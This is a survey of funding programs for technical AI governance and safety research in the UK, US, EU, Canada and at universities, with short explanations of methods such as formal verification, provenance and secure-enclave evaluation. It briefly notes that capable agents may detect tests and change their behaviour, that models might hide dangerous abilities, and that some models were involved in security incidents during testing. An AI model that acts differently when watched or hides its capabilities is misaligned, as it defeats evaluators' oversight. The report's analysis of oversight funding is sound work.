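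The grant process was slower than the launch publicity suggested. The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 12 weeks just to assess expressions of interest. Applicants who passed that stage would spend four to six weeks writing a full proposal with an AISI researcher. AISI then allowed 12 more weeks for a decision, and projects would start within four weeks of signing an agreement. The whole sequence could take 32 to 34 weeks, not counting contract delays.

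Payment was a bigger obstacle for small organisations. AISI originally planned to pay only after approving a project's final report, with earlier instalments in some cases. Without instalments, a non-profit with a £200,000 grant for a year's work would have had to spend the whole £200,000 before being reimbursed. Few small charities could do that. After applicants complained, AISI switched to paying monthly in arrears, as it explained in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The same non-profit would then spend about £16,700 in a typical month and claim it back soon afterwards.

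At the same time, three months after the launch, AISI also published guidance on which costs it would cover and rewrote its list of priority areas to match its own research agenda. Applicants in March might therefore have aimed at slightly different priorities from applicants in July.

Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, lists a closing date of 1 August 2025. An application sent that day could have taken until late March 2026 to become a project, which fits the notice's start date of 1 April 2026. However, the notice lists the same day as the end date, so the start date may only be a placeholder.

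AISI does not appear to have announced who received the grants. If it spent the whole £5 million, it funded between 25 projects (at the maximum grant) and 100 (at the minimum). Without a public list of recipients, it is hard to judge the fund or to tell how much went to alignment and how much to safeguards and control, the areas closest to what a regulator needs. Researchers elsewhere also can't see which questions AISI has already paid someone to answer. Some projects may have started only in spring 2026, so a shortage of published results is less surprising than the missing list.

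### Who paid for the Alignment Project?

The Alignment Project is much larger, and the UK government is only one of its funders. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced it on 30 July 2025 as a global fund of over £15 million. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, the government announced new partners and total funding of £27 million.

| Type of partner | At or soon after launch | Joined by February 2026 |
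|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research institutes | Canadian AI Safety Institute; CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation; UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

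According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million in new funding. The other partners' contributions are not public, so outsiders can't work out how much came from British taxpayers. Some of the funding may also be in kind, since AISI offered grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models.

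The £15 million available at launch was a large sum for this area of research, worth about $20 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's pledge. Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

Company funding raises a question about AISI's independence, because AISI tests models made by some of the donors. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, and that AISI oversees the selection. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, so OpenAI's pledge equals roughly a month's running costs. On this evidence, influence over the testing seems unlikely. A stronger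 concern is that companies may prefer to fund research they can use themselves, and would have less reason to pay for a tool that catches them breaking a rule.

### How AISI chose the 60 projects

Universities, non-profits and companies could apply to the Alignment Project, whereas companies were not eligible for the Challenge Fund. AISI also improved the payment terms. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI would pay monthly in arrears from the start and, in exceptional cases, make one payment in advance.

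The timetable was also much tighter. According to its *How to apply*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to give first-stage results on 17 September, a week after the deadline. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to finish a full proposal, and AISI aimed to decide by 19 November, ten weeks after the deadline. The public announcement came three months later, though AISI may have told applicants earlier.

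The 800 or so applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results, and shortlisted 101. AISI staff helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them more fully. About 60% of the shortlist received money, compared with a quarter of the shortlist for systemic grants. AISI thus rejected most applicants on the basis of short applications, as Coefficient Giving also did, and spent staff time on proposals that had a good chance of funding.

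The funded projects are in eight countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that four Canadian researchers received funding. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are Amii fellows whose money came through CIFAR's program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Partners can therefore support researchers in their own country within a shared competition.

The non-profit LawZero received a grant, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and it does not list them among those who assessed proposals. Bengio may therefore have had no part in the decision, but AISI did not explain how it handled the conflict of interest when it announced the grant.

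### Which alignment projects could help governance?

In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A developer could use the answers to make a safer product without involving a regulator, so the Alignment Project is adjacent to technical AI governance. Including its £27 million in a total for the field would obscure the £1 million or less that the systemic grants contributed.

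Some of its research could still help regulators. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three projects. In the one closest to governance, economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that give people good incentives, to AI systems. They are modeling how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time, and studying what a system should remember and deliberately forget, which they call memory design.

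An AI agent's memory is a promising target for rules because an agent, unlike a human negotiator, can be made to forget a conversation. An agent that bargains for thousands of competing businesses could help them fix prices if it remembers what each one is willing to pay. A regulator could require the agent to erase each client's information before serving the next, and an auditor would then need a way to confirm the erasure. The economists could show whether the rule would work, but developing a way to confirm the erasure would be a separate engineering problem, which none of AISI's three schemes obviously funds.

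LawZero's project, Scientist AI, could help auditors in a different way. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Auditors who read these exchanges would learn more than they would from the answers alone, if the text reflects how the system reaches its conclusions. The project also tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. For now, this would apply only to systems built on LawZero's design, and a regulator could not demand the same record for a commercial model that doesn't produce one.

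The remaining example is a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models today's optimisers will produce. Their method follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this makes models easier to steer towards safe behaviour. The method might also help an inspector judge whether a finished model is a plausible result of the training its developer declared, but this is a distant possibility, and the researchers' stated interest is in steering models.

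### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government expected a second round that summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) still gave that timing on its website in March. By August, AISI had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants.

AISI gave no reason for not running a second round, but the first had probably used up the budget. In February the government said £27 million was available to the fund, and by August AISI said it had awarded over £27 million in the first round. If both statements are accurate, a second round would have needed new money. Two of the three schemes have stopped after one round despite a public promise of another, and the Challenge Fund has also closed.

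Changes of minister do not explain this. The UK had a new Chancellor, John Healey, by the Budget of 28 October 2026, but the AI minister was still Kanishka Narayan, who held the post when the project made its first awards. No announcement links changes in the grant schemes to a change of minister, and the government's support for AISI itself has grown. The Budget gave the institute an extra £120 million, almost twice the annual budget that Mint reported. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern about AI, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

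How much of the £120 million will reach outside researchers is unclear. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the money is meant to support AISI's testing and research, which could mean salaries and computing power inside the institute. That would fit the advice in Reuel and Bucknall's policy brief and would not necessarily be a loss to the field, but it would not help an academic who needs a grant. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists a £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund, which belongs to a national cyber-defence program and has no stated connection to AISI's Challenge Fund.

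People working on problems like C3Infer's may have another route to funding. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research program by AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre on protecting the computers that run AI. The program covers threats including theft of model weights and the actions of autonomous agents, and aims for strong protection that doesn't slow the systems down. So far the government has issued a call for information, a step that usually comes before any decision about what to buy or fund.

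## What have other public bodies funded?

Outside AISI, the UK and US governments have mostly paid for research that regulators might use later. ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the FlexHEG reports, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI program. That is more than twice the budget of AISI's Alignment Project, but only one strand of Safeguarded AI deals with governance. In the US, AI Forge planned to offer universities $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, but appears to have announced no awards by late November 2026. The European Commission buys technical help under contract.

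| Program | Funder | Class | Sum | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Partial | £59 million | At least 18 projects in mathematical theory, plus others |
| BOLD and SOFAIR | UK public funds | Adjacent at most | £60 million | Two university-led labs |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Adjacent | $40 million | None announced |
| Artificial Intelligence Quantified | DARPA | Adjacent | $3.7 million for one contract | Kitware, a software company |
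| TRAILS | NSF and the US standards agency NIST | Adjacent | $20 million | Five seed projects in the latest round |

### ARIA drops the gatekeeper

ARIA started Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries while staying within mathematical guarantees. The AI would act through a "gatekeeper", which would let it operate only if it could be shown to meet a safety specification. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

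Two years later, the agency gave up on that route. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the program's aims, that AI had improved faster than ARIA expected and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Because of the faster progress, the program moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools. It now aims to make society more resilient by using AI agents to "model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems" (ARIA, *Funded projects*). In a cyber-physical system, software controls something physical, such as a power grid.

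The change weakened the program's link to AI regulation. A gatekeeper would have given governments something specific to require of AI developers, whereas verified software for a power grid is useful whether or not anyone regulates AI. ARIA's second reason is also relevant to the FlexHEG work, because a chip that can prove compliance with a treaty is much less useful if governments cannot agree on a treaty.

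### How a proof could help an inspector

The tools that ARIA is paying for are still relevant to inspectors because they separate the work of proving a claim from the work of checking it. The method, called formal verification, has four parts:

1. A model describes the system and its surroundings in mathematical terms.
2. A specification states which behaviour is acceptable, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
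3. A certificate provides evidence that the modelled system meets the specification.
4. A checker, which is a small and trusted program, confirms that the certificate is valid.

Finding a certificate can be very hard even when checking it is easy. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. AI agents could do the searching, and an inspector would only have to trust the checker, not the agents.

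Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA project on one kind of certificate, called a supermartingale. Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant. The certificate gives every possible state of the plant a risk score of zero or more, and the checker confirms two things:

- Every dangerous state has a score of at least 1.
- From any other state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score.

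If the plant starts with a score of 0.001, the probability that it ever reaches a dangerous state is at most 0.001. This is because the average score across all the plant's possible futures, with each one stopped if it enters a dangerous state, can never rise above 0.001. If a share *p* of those futures ended in danger, with scores of at least 1, the average would be at least *p*, so *p* cannot be more than 0.001.

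Behavioural tests give only a lower bound on harm, but a certificate gives an upper bound on its probability, even for events too rare to show up in testing.

However, the limit applies only to the model. If the plant's engineers left out the possibility of a hacker changing the sensor readings, the certificate would not cover that risk. The approach also needs a mathematical specification. Writing one is feasible for pressure in a tank, but nobody knows how to do it for a general instruction such as "do not help criminals". A regulator of chatbots would therefore get much less from the program than a regulator of industrial equipment.

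Ammann recognises part of this problem. She writes that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. ARIA is funding tools to help them, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### The governance strand

ARIA calls the strand closest to technical AI governance "sociotechnical integration". One of its questions is how a proof can be useful to an organisation that did not produce it, such as a regulator deciding whether to accept a company's safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough).

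A regulator would first have to know that the proof is about the system in use. A company might prove that version 3 of its controller is safe and then install version 4. Attestation, which Imperial College's C3Infer project also uses, could partly solve this problem. The company may also want to keep its design secret. Ammann suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check a certificate without seeing sensitive information, but says researchers still need to adapt these techniques to proofs as large as ARIA expects. Daniel Kang's team is taking a similar approach to AI audits with Open Philanthropy funding.

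Someone also has to choose the specification. In the chemical plant example, the people living nearby may disagree with the owner about whether a 0.1% chance of disaster is acceptable. ARIA wants ways for different groups to deliberate over such limits, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences when researchers know them only partly. It also asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable after deployment.

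Safeguarded AI is only partly a technical AI governance program, because ARIA names these questions as one of four strands in its tooling work. Most of the program's £59 million pays for mathematics, software and industrial applications, so the full amount should not go into a total for the field.

### Who received ARIA's money?

ARIA lists at least 18 projects on the underlying theory and marks seven as closed. Most project leaders are mathematicians and computer scientists at universities. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford, for example, is working on formal certification of AI agents. ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy at the non-profit ALTER and independent researchers, including David Corfield and Matteo Capucci. Open Philanthropy's governance call preferred applicants with ties to an established institution, so ARIA may have been the easier funder for a theorist working alone.

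Much of this work is far from what an inspector needs. ARIA expected the theory teams to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems would use to write models, specifications and certificates. By May 2026 it had allocated all its tooling money, including the governance strand, but still had some for applications. It was accepting proposals on cybersecurity, which it chose as the initial focus because AI is making attacks easier.

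Work under the tooling part of the program is open-source or permissively licensed by default, so a regulator could use it without negotiating with its authors. Teams building applications may keep some of their results private. The program ends in 2027, and Ammann lists maintaining the open tools after that as an unsolved problem.

### Scaling Trust, BOLD and SOFAIR

Scaling Trust, a related ARIA program, was also open to applicants in 2026. It focuses on AI agents that act for different people and need to negotiate securely with each other. Suppose one company's agent agrees to buy 10,000 batteries from another's. If the sale went wrong, a court or regulator would need to know whom each agent represented, what they agreed and whether each side kept to the agreement. Signed messages could settle the first two points. The third is harder because it may depend on information that a company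 wants to hide, such as its stock levels. Tools for checking such deals would be useful to regulators, but the companies making the deals would probably use them first, so the program is best treated as related to technical AI governance research rather than part of it.

In June 2026, the UK also put £60 million into AI labs led by Oxford and University College London, known as BOLD and SOFAIR. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents the money as an alternative to competing with large technology companies on cash and computing power. That is a reason to fund AI research in general, so the £60 million should not be counted as technical AI governance funding unless the labs take up questions such as how to audit a model, even though it is about as much as the whole Safeguarded AI program.

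### What AI Forge wants universities to solve

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests advanced models. The goal, according to NSF's *AI Forge*, is AI that operators can understand, that stays secure when someone tries to disrupt it, and that is "more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings".

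The program follows a recommendation in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities, the agencies chose the research questions through a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA argues that companies neglect these challenges because solving them brings no immediate profit.

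Solving several of the challenges would help an inspector, although none of the three areas is called governance. One challenge is to record an AI system's whole history, from training to deployment, including the parts that other AI systems wrote. DARPA calls this provenance and suggests several ways to establish it.

With cryptographic signing, a developer computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and signs it. An inspector can then compute the fingerprint of the copy in use, which will not match if even one weight has changed. A match shows that the copy is the model the developer signed, but not how it behaves. With a reproducible training pipeline, an inspector could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model, though for a large model this could cost about as much as the original training.

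In another method, "diff testing", the tester gives two versions the same inputs and compares the outputs. This takes few resources, but it can miss rare changes. If an update makes a model behave differently on one input in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of finding a difference.

DARPA also wants methods for finding out why AI agents fail after long sequences of actions, without access to the model's internal workings. Suppose an agent that manages spare parts orders the wrong engine at step 400. An investigator who suspects an ambiguous email the agent read at step 12 could remove it and rerun the agent many times. If the agent orders the wrong engine in 90 of 100 runs with the email and 5 of 100 without it, the email is a likely cause. Such methods could supply the detail that incident databases built from news reports lack. They require a trustworthy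 log, so DARPA also asks for verifiable records of a system's interactions.

Another challenge is to develop evaluations that predict real performance. DARPA says existing benchmarks do this poorly, partly because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Regulators face the same problem with models that might hide a dangerous ability.

AI Forge is an adjacent program because its intended users are military and intelligence staff who need to trust their own systems. A defence agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer hands over its records, while a regulator usually needs a law to get them. The three challenges described here would therefore produce useful methods but would not solve regulators' problem of access. The program's interpretability and control challenges also don't cover checking a chip's location or proving facts to a rival state.

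### What the program pays, and who can apply

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information issued on launch day, outlined plans for several awards a year, for projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more lasting up to a year. It surveyed universities' capabilities and did not invite proposals. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses.

The first real call was less generous. According to *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, which operates the program's website, each project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Projects receive computing power on top of that, through cloud services and credits for commercial models.

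The government has given one figure for the whole AI Forge program, $40 million under an agreement between the defence department and NSF. The figure comes from a press release reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If all the money went to projects, it would pay for 26 at the $1.5 million limit or 13 at $3 million. The real number is likely to be lower if the same money has to cover computing power and administration. The release does not include a time period for the $40 million.

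Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. At a large university, a cryptographer who works on provenance may therefore have to compete with colleagues in interpretability for the chance to apply to DARPA. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. National laboratories are not eligible, even as partners. Projects should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so regulators in other countries could use them.

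AI companies have considerable influence over the program. They helped choose the challenges and have a place in the forum that runs the program, and DARPA tells them that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Their involvement gives universities access to models and computing power that they could not afford, but it also lets the companies help decide how others will check their products. This concern is stronger here than with OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, where AISI oversaw the selection of projects.

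### Has AI Forge made any awards?

There is no public sign of one. Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. It collects short proposals and passes them to a governing council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates a contract with each university, and each project has 12 months to produce a demonstration.

GovSignals' *AI Forge* described the first cycle as closed by late August 2026. At that time the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's page mentioned no awards in late October, and neither did the program's website a month later. The agencies may have chosen winners without announcing them, or the contracts may have taken longer than the agencies hoped. DARPA had asked universities whether they could sign a contract within 30 days of selection, which suggests it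 expected delays. Either way, the first projects are unlikely to finish before autumn 2027.

The second cycle looks slightly closer to governance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. One of its questions is how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Regulators face this question whenever a company updates a model that has already passed an inspection.

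### Smaller US awards

DARPA also buys evaluation tools. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract under DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified program, which combines theory and experiments to work out when an AI system's performance can be guaranteed. Kitware is building a toolkit called MAGNET and leading the program's testing. The work belongs in the assessment row of Reuel and Bucknall's grid, but DARPA wants to learn when it can rely on AI in fields such as defence and medicine.

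The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four universities led by the University of Maryland, has a $20 million award from NSF and NIST. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes TRAILS's latest round of small grants, worth $40,000 to $160,000 each. One team will use reports from the AI Incident Database to study why people react differently to the same AI failure. That could help a regulator explain its decisions to the public, though it would not improve the incident records. Like AI Forge and the Kitware contract, TRAILS is an adjacent program.

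### Buying answers in Europe

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It needs technical help with questions such as whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts to provide this help, worth about €9 million in total. The contracts covered chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and other risks. This counts as dedicated funding under the intended-use test because the AI Office will use the results in enforcement.

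A contract differs from a research grant mainly in who sets the question. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding program, the Commission publishes broad topics and researchers propose what to study within them. A grantee who finds that a test cannot work can publish that result, while a contractor hired to deliver the test has failed to do the job.

Contracts also affect who learns from the work. A regulator has good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train its model to pass. But academics need to publish, and other researchers need to see a method to find its faults. So the AI Office's approach suits carrying out evaluations that already exist in some form. It is much less suited to questions such as how to prove which data went into a model, because nobody could yet write a contract for that work.

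### Canada and the Asia-Pacific

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs the institute's program for projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Two Canadian researchers received Alignment Project money through CIFAR, but alignment research mostly helps developers. The institute's program is therefore best classed as adjacent to technical AI governance, although individual projects may be more closely related.

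Australia and South Korea contributed to a joint commitment of more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Governments and foundations made the commitment in November 2024, when the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The grid lists the detection of AI-generated content as a verification problem, but it does not cover other research on these risks, such as studies of how deepfakes affect their victims, so the commitment counts as partial.

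Australia's institute also joined the Alignment Project later. Japan and Singapore have AI safety institutes too, but an institute that tests systems with its own staff spends money on technical governance without awarding grants, so lists of awards will miss that spending.

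## What have universities and fellowships paid for?

Universities run grant schemes, host research groups that outside donors pay for, and train PhD students on fellowships that cover fees and living costs. Georgetown University's Foundational Research Grants have done the most for technical AI governance of any university grant scheme. At least four of their nine published awards clearly belong to the field, though Georgetown does not publish the amounts. Newer schemes at Stanford University and CRAIG, the four-university centre on responsible AI, usually offer $100,000 or less per project and mostly fund other subjects.

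| Scheme | Class | Who can apply | Grant size | Length | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research Grants (Georgetown) | Partial | Universities and non-profit research organisations | Up to $750,000 in the 2023 and 2024 calls | Up to 24 months | Nine listed |
| Policy research grants (Stanford HAI and Hoover) | Adjacent | Stanford scholars, in pairs | $100,000 | 12 months | Three |
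| CRAIG | Partial | Faculty at its four universities | $50,000 to $75,000, exceptionally $100,000 | Up to 12 months | Decisions due June 2026 |

University laboratories have also received money from funders outside academia. They won about a quarter of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's FlexHEG grants and could apply to Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals on chip verification.

### Georgetown's grants to outside teams

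The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Georgetown think tank that studies technology and national security. Its staff do most of its research, but the Foundational Research Grants pay for technical work elsewhere. According to CSET's *Foundational Research Grants*, the program has four areas of interest: assurance for general-purpose AI, tools that let outsiders examine a company's system, the risks and regulation of the most advanced models, and ways to keep AI systems away from unauthorised users.

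CSET opened its first call in 2023, a year before Reuel and Bucknall's team defined the field. In CSET's *Call for research ideas*, "assurance" meant gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers have methods for this with ordinary software and with autonomous machines that perform one task in a known setting, but no established method suited a large model that might receive any request. CSET wanted to know whether this gap would last, and was open to funding researchers who argued that there was none. The purpose was to help policymakers judge whether such systems could ever do safety-critical work, so CSET was less interested in higher scores on existing safety benchmarks.

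The next call, CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* of 2024, dealt with how developers release new models. Much of the thinking on this took place inside Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders had little basis for judging the companies' decisions. CSET asked for practical tools in three areas:

- assessing a model's risks before release
- finding options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret
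- monitoring a model after release and responding to misuse

Applicants sent one or two pages by 3 July 2024, and CSET planned to choose the winners by 4 October. It capped indirect costs, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10%. US universities often charge federal agencies over 50% on top of a project's direct costs. At 50%, a $750,000 grant would leave $500,000 for research, while at 10% it leaves about $682,000. The university has to cover the difference, which may make its administrators less keen on the grant.

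CSET says a further call, on the risks of models that companies use internally, is still in progress. The subject matters to regulators because a rule that takes effect when a company releases a model does not cover one that it uses only in-house. Grantable's *Foundational Research Grants*, a listing on a grants website last updated in May 2025, gives a higher limit of $1 million.

### Which of the nine awards are technical governance?

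CSET does not say which call each award came from. The table groups the awards by the capacity in Reuel and Bucknall's grid that best fits each title.

| Recipient | Subject | Closest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, Stanford | What access auditors need to a model | Access |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | Support for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes | Access |
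| Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, UC Berkeley | Defining intolerable risks from frontier AI | Operationalization |
| Partnership on AI | Monitoring AI agents after deployment | Assessment |
| Peter Henderson, Princeton | Safety of different ways to release a model | Security |
| Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford | Progress and outlook for AI reliability | Assessment |
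| Tim Rudner, New York University | Measuring uncertainty in language models | Assessment |
| Center for AI Safety | Measuring and reducing AI deception | Assessment |
| Python Software Foundation | Reporting security incidents in a library of Python software | No clear fit |

The first four clearly pass the intended-use test. Henderson's work and Corso and Kochenderfer's plausibly do too, since they could inform decisions on which uses or releases to allow. That is a higher proportion than in AISI's systemic safety scheme, where between one and five of the 20 projects qualified. If CSET's $750,000 limit applied to every award, the first four together cost at most $3 million.

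The Stanford project on auditors addresses a choice lawmakers will have to make between more reliable audits and better protection for a model's weights. If researchers could establish the least access a reliable audit needs, a law could require only that much.

Two of the three Berkeley grantees also co-wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper on when a risk should count as intolerable. They posted it five months after CSET planned to finish choosing its grantees. The subject matches the grant, but it is unclear whether the grant paid for the paper.

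None of the nine titles mentions chips. The Shareway's *Foundational Research Grants*, another directory listing, lists hardware-based mechanisms for governing AI as a program priority, perhaps from an earlier version of CSET's page. CSET now mentions hardware only as one way to let outsiders examine a system without exposing the developer's secrets. OpenMined has gone furthest with that idea.

### Testing a model without seeing it

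An outside test usually puts one side at risk, because either the evaluator reveals its questions or the developer hands over its model. OpenMined's software, PySyft, aims to protect both sides by running the test inside a secure enclave, the walled-off part of a processor that Reuel and colleagues suggested for audits.

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

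1. Each side stores its secret material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher writes the test using only the fakes.
3. Both sides read the code, check that the enclave is genuine and approve the run.
4. The real model and questions travel to the enclave in encrypted form, and only the authorised people receive the results.
5. The enclave shuts down and deletes what remains.

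Approving and running one test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time reaching agreement. At that rate, 100 separately approved tests would take about 45 hours of meetings, so the team saw faster approval as a problem for future research.

The pilot used public material in place of secrets, namely GPT-2 (a 2019 model that anyone can download) and five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the exercise as using infrastructure that lets governments scrutinise proprietary models, but the pilot did not include a proprietary model.

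According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind let AVERI (Miles Brundage's audit institute) and Singapore's AI safety institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

This is progress on a problem for which Reuel and colleagues found no established practice in 2024. However, Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and running a larger one across many chips could leak information through the timing of messages between the chips. The enclaves also ran on Google Cloud, so Google owned both the model and the machines. Trask and colleagues argue that testers don't need to trust the cloud provider, because the hardware's signed statements would reveal tampering. A regulator in a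 dispute with Google might still prefer another host.

OpenMined thanks CSET for initial funding and credits several years of support from Coefficient Giving with taking the work from prototypes to the Gemini tests. CSET lists its award as help for the Christchurch Call, an international effort against violent extremist content online, so the grant's title does not show that it was used in AI testing.

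### University groups that depend on donors

Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million over three years. Most of this money predates 2024 and paid for policy analysis, so it does not belong in a total for technical AI governance.

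Some of CSET's own output is technical, though. In December 2024 it launched AGORA, a searchable database of AI laws, regulations and standards. For 2026 it planned to publish technical data on more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors, which could help officials decide which chips export controls should cover. Both belong in the grid's ecosystem monitoring row.

CSET's 2024 report listed Open Philanthropy as its only donor of $10 million or more. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list it as a 2025 donor under either of its names. That list covers gifts made in 2025, so CSET may still have been receiving money from earlier grants. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, were the largest donors that year, each giving $1 million or more. Apple and Nvidia gave much less. CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its independence, but a centre that funds research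 on how to audit AI companies is in a stronger position if those companies are minor donors.

The future of the grants program is also uncertain. Its director, Helen Toner, became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025, and the 2025 report, unlike the 2024 report, does not describe the program's work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relies on the same philanthropic funder. Its $5.4 million grant for technical AI governance comes to about $1.36 million a year, enough for five or six people at $250,000 each, or more at typical British salaries. CSET's 2024 call cites an earlier Oxford Martin publication, by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, on the access to closed models that outside researchers need. CSET then funded Liang and Ho to study what auditors need. A standing group can keep working on a question like this between grants. Berkeley's AI Security Initiative is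 less secure if it depends on single-project awards like the one CSET gave it for work on risk thresholds.

### Small grants at Stanford and CRAIG

In April 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at the university, invited proposals on AI and geopolitics. Each team needed one leader from a technical field and one from the social sciences or humanities. Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026) announced three winners. Their work will run until 31 July 2027, according to the Hoover Institution.

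Two of the projects use AI as a research tool rather than studying AI systems. Kochenderfer, who also received a CSET grant, and Amy Zegart are building agents that search satellite images and documents for signs of secret nuclear programs. Michael Tomz and Diyi Yang will use an AI interviewer to compare public opinion on AI in the US and China. Zegart also spoke for the grant program in the announcement, and Stanford HAI did not say who chose the winners.

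The remaining project, by Jennifer Pan and Sanmi Koyejo, comes closer to technical AI governance. Interest groups may use AI agents to write thousands of comments on a proposed rule, and the government may use other agents to summarise them. Pan and Koyejo will use past US-China trade cases to study whether the origin of the underlying model affects what the agents write and which points survive the summary. If a Chinese model would give officials a different summary than an American one, the case for making agencies disclose their models would be stronger. They also plan a public dataset showing which models political agents use. To enforce a disclosure rule, inspectors would also need a way to identify the model behind an agent whose owner lied about it.

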